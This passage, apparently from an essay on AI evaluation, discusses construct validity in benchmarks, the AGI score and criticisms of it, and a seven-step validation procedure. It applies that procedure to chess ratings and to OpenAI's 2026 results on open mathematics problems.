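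*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to cover. It also cites a European Commission review that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and gaming. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on each question. Outsiders could then run Desai and colleagues' analyses without first using about a thousand hours of computing time to collect the answers.

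### Human tests for machines

AI researchers can borrow a construct from psychology instead of inventing one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score, and 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58. GPT-4 got 8 of its points for general knowledge and none for reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, vision or hearing.

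This approach has an advantage over picking popular tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that earlier theory fixes the list of abilities, so a developer cannot pass by excelling at a favourable few. It adds that the AGI score covers many areas but does not test how well a system copes with new conditions.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging ability scores because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for reasoning would score 90 out of 100. Multiplying the ten scores would prevent this, since a single zero makes the product zero. But a deaf person would then also score zero despite having general intelligence, so neither formula suits every purpose.

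*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that test makers calibrate human tests to a particular population of people, so using them on machines without fresh validation risks misdescribing what they measure. For example, repeating a list of digits is a good test of a person's short-term memory because most people struggle after about seven. A language model can reread the list in its prompt as it answers, so repeating 500 digits would be little evidence that its memory is 70 times as good as a person's.

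The AGI score's division into ten abilities also comes from human psychology. Psychologists treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities because they are distinct enough in people, but Desai and colleagues could not separate them in language models. A machine may have fewer than ten abilities, or ten different ones. Finding out requires new factor analyses with models as the subjects, and the few done so far disagree on the number of factors.

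Both sides have a point, because people can use the AGI score in two ways. It is reasonable as an inventory of what an educated adult can do, and checking a machine against that inventory requires a fair sample of tasks but no theory of how minds work. People can also use the score to predict how a machine will do at things that are not on the test, as psychologists do with intelligence tests for people. But researchers have found the links between test scores and other performance only in people, and anyone making such predictions would have to show that those links hold in machines too. Tests designed for AI would need the same evidence.

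### A procedure

The following seven steps combine these theories and reviews. Their order matters because it is easy to collect impressive results and decide afterwards what they prove.

1. Name the claim, including which systems it covers and what people will use it for. "Model A repairs Python programs better than model B" requires far less evidence than "model A is more intelligent".
2. Define the construct and say what would not count. Cronbach and Meehl warned that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean physical assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one and not the other. The same is true of "AGI".
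3. Sample tasks from a range described in advance, and report how many the system attempted as well as how many it solved.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores mean something different. With a language model, researchers can also change details that should not matter, such as the answer format.
5. Compare the scores with related and unrelated tests, using more than one format and models of similar age and size.
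6. Predict an outcome outside the test, and write the prediction down before measuring the outcome.
7. Look for disproof. The most useful case is a system that does well on the test but clearly lacks the construct. If none exists, researchers can try to build one, as Tang did with a tiny network that solves chess puzzles.

Few benchmark makers could do all of this for every use of their test. A company comparing two coding assistants for its own projects can go straight from the first step to the sixth by trying both on real work. The other steps matter more when the claim goes beyond what anyone has measured.

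### A chess rating

Whether a chess rating passes the procedure depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the higher-rated player will usually win, the tasks are real games and anyone can check the predictions against later results. When the predictions drifted from the results, FIDE could see the error and correct it.

The claim that a chess rating measures general intelligence in people has much weaker support. Chess is a single game, so it covers a small part of general intelligence, and studies of memory suggest that masters depend heavily on learned chess patterns. Ratings also correlate much less with IQ than Raven's matrices do, even after generous corrections for range restriction and random error.

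Cronbach and Meehl's limits on how much of chess skill reflects general ability contradict each other in the best data. Among the Oxfordshire schoolchildren, chess scores correlated at 0.55 with IQ, which gives a lower limit of 30%, and at 0.90 with practice, which gives an upper limit of 19%. The limits conflict because the method assumes that practice is independent of general ability, and the abler children had practised more. Their chess skill reflected both ability and practice, and the two contributions can't be separated using chess scores alone.

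Coaching provides another check. Cronbach and Meehl cite the argument that a test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching for it also improves pupils' intellectual work at school, and poor validity if coaching improves only the test score. Chess lessons make children better at chess, but the large English trial found no benefit in their other schoolwork.

For machines, the fourth and seventh steps are enough to reject the claim that chess measures general intelligence, because Deep Blue reached a champion's strength by searching and had no other ability. The narrower claim that chess scores track general ability among ordinary language models is harder to reject, but it has exceptions, such as the 2023 model that plays far better chess than GPT-5.5.

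### Open mathematics problems

Open mathematics problems seem a much more convincing test of intelligence. Nobody knows the solutions, so a model cannot have memorised them, and a computer can often check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

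OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

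These results establish that AI can do original research in mathematics. Proving new theorems is itself such research, so no further outcome is needed. Showing that a model able to do this must have general ability requires all seven steps, starting with a definition. General ability could be defined as the ability to do most intellectual tasks that an educated adult can do, including unfamiliar ones.

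All the sampled tasks come from one subject, so they cover only part of this construct, however hard they are. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and may have fully solved fewer. That is remarkable for problems mathematicians had left open, but the rate is hard to interpret. Experts have failed to solve some open problems for decades, while others have had little attention, and no group of mathematicians has tried the same 4,000 for comparison.

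Outside mathematicians chose the problems for a smaller test called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that 11 mathematicians took ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, and the company withdrew its claim to a sixth. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. Having outside mathematicians choose the problems is fairer, but with only ten problems, a score of five is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

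A proof shows more about how a system got its answer than a chess move does, because it contains the argument for the result. If a computer has verified the proof, each step follows from earlier ones. But a finished proof may not show how the model found it. The model may have understood the problem deeply, or it may have tried known techniques much faster than a person could. Moshkovitz's remark about a new construction makes the second explanation less likely for that proof. For the other proofs, records of the model's failed attempts would help determine which explanation is right.

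It is hard to know how the October model would do on other tests while it remains unreleased, but a related model offers some evidence. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from August 2026 in fields ranging from geometry to cryptography. An internal version of Astra found all ten solutions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the next month, was also good at software engineering and at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In this case, the ability to prove new theorems came with a wide range of other abilities, though the model was not the best at all of them.

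To test an outside prediction, researchers would need several models that had attempted the same open problems. They might predict, for example, that the models that solved the most problems would also be best at planning laboratory experiments, and have scientists judge the plans without knowing which model wrote them. A strong correlation among models of similar size would be good evidence for the wider claim. If the best theorem-prover planned experiments no better than the rest, its success on the open problems would be evidence of little beyond mathematical ability.

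A machine does not need general ability to solve an open problem. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. EQP could only manipulate equations. It does not show that a narrow program could match the October results, because it solved one problem of a kind that suited it, whereas OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds.

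A narrower claim is still plausible: a language model that can solve open problems in many areas of mathematics will usually be capable in other subjects too. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much they practise writing proofs. If the copy with more practice solved many more open problems but was no better at anything else, success at open problems would be poor evidence of general ability.
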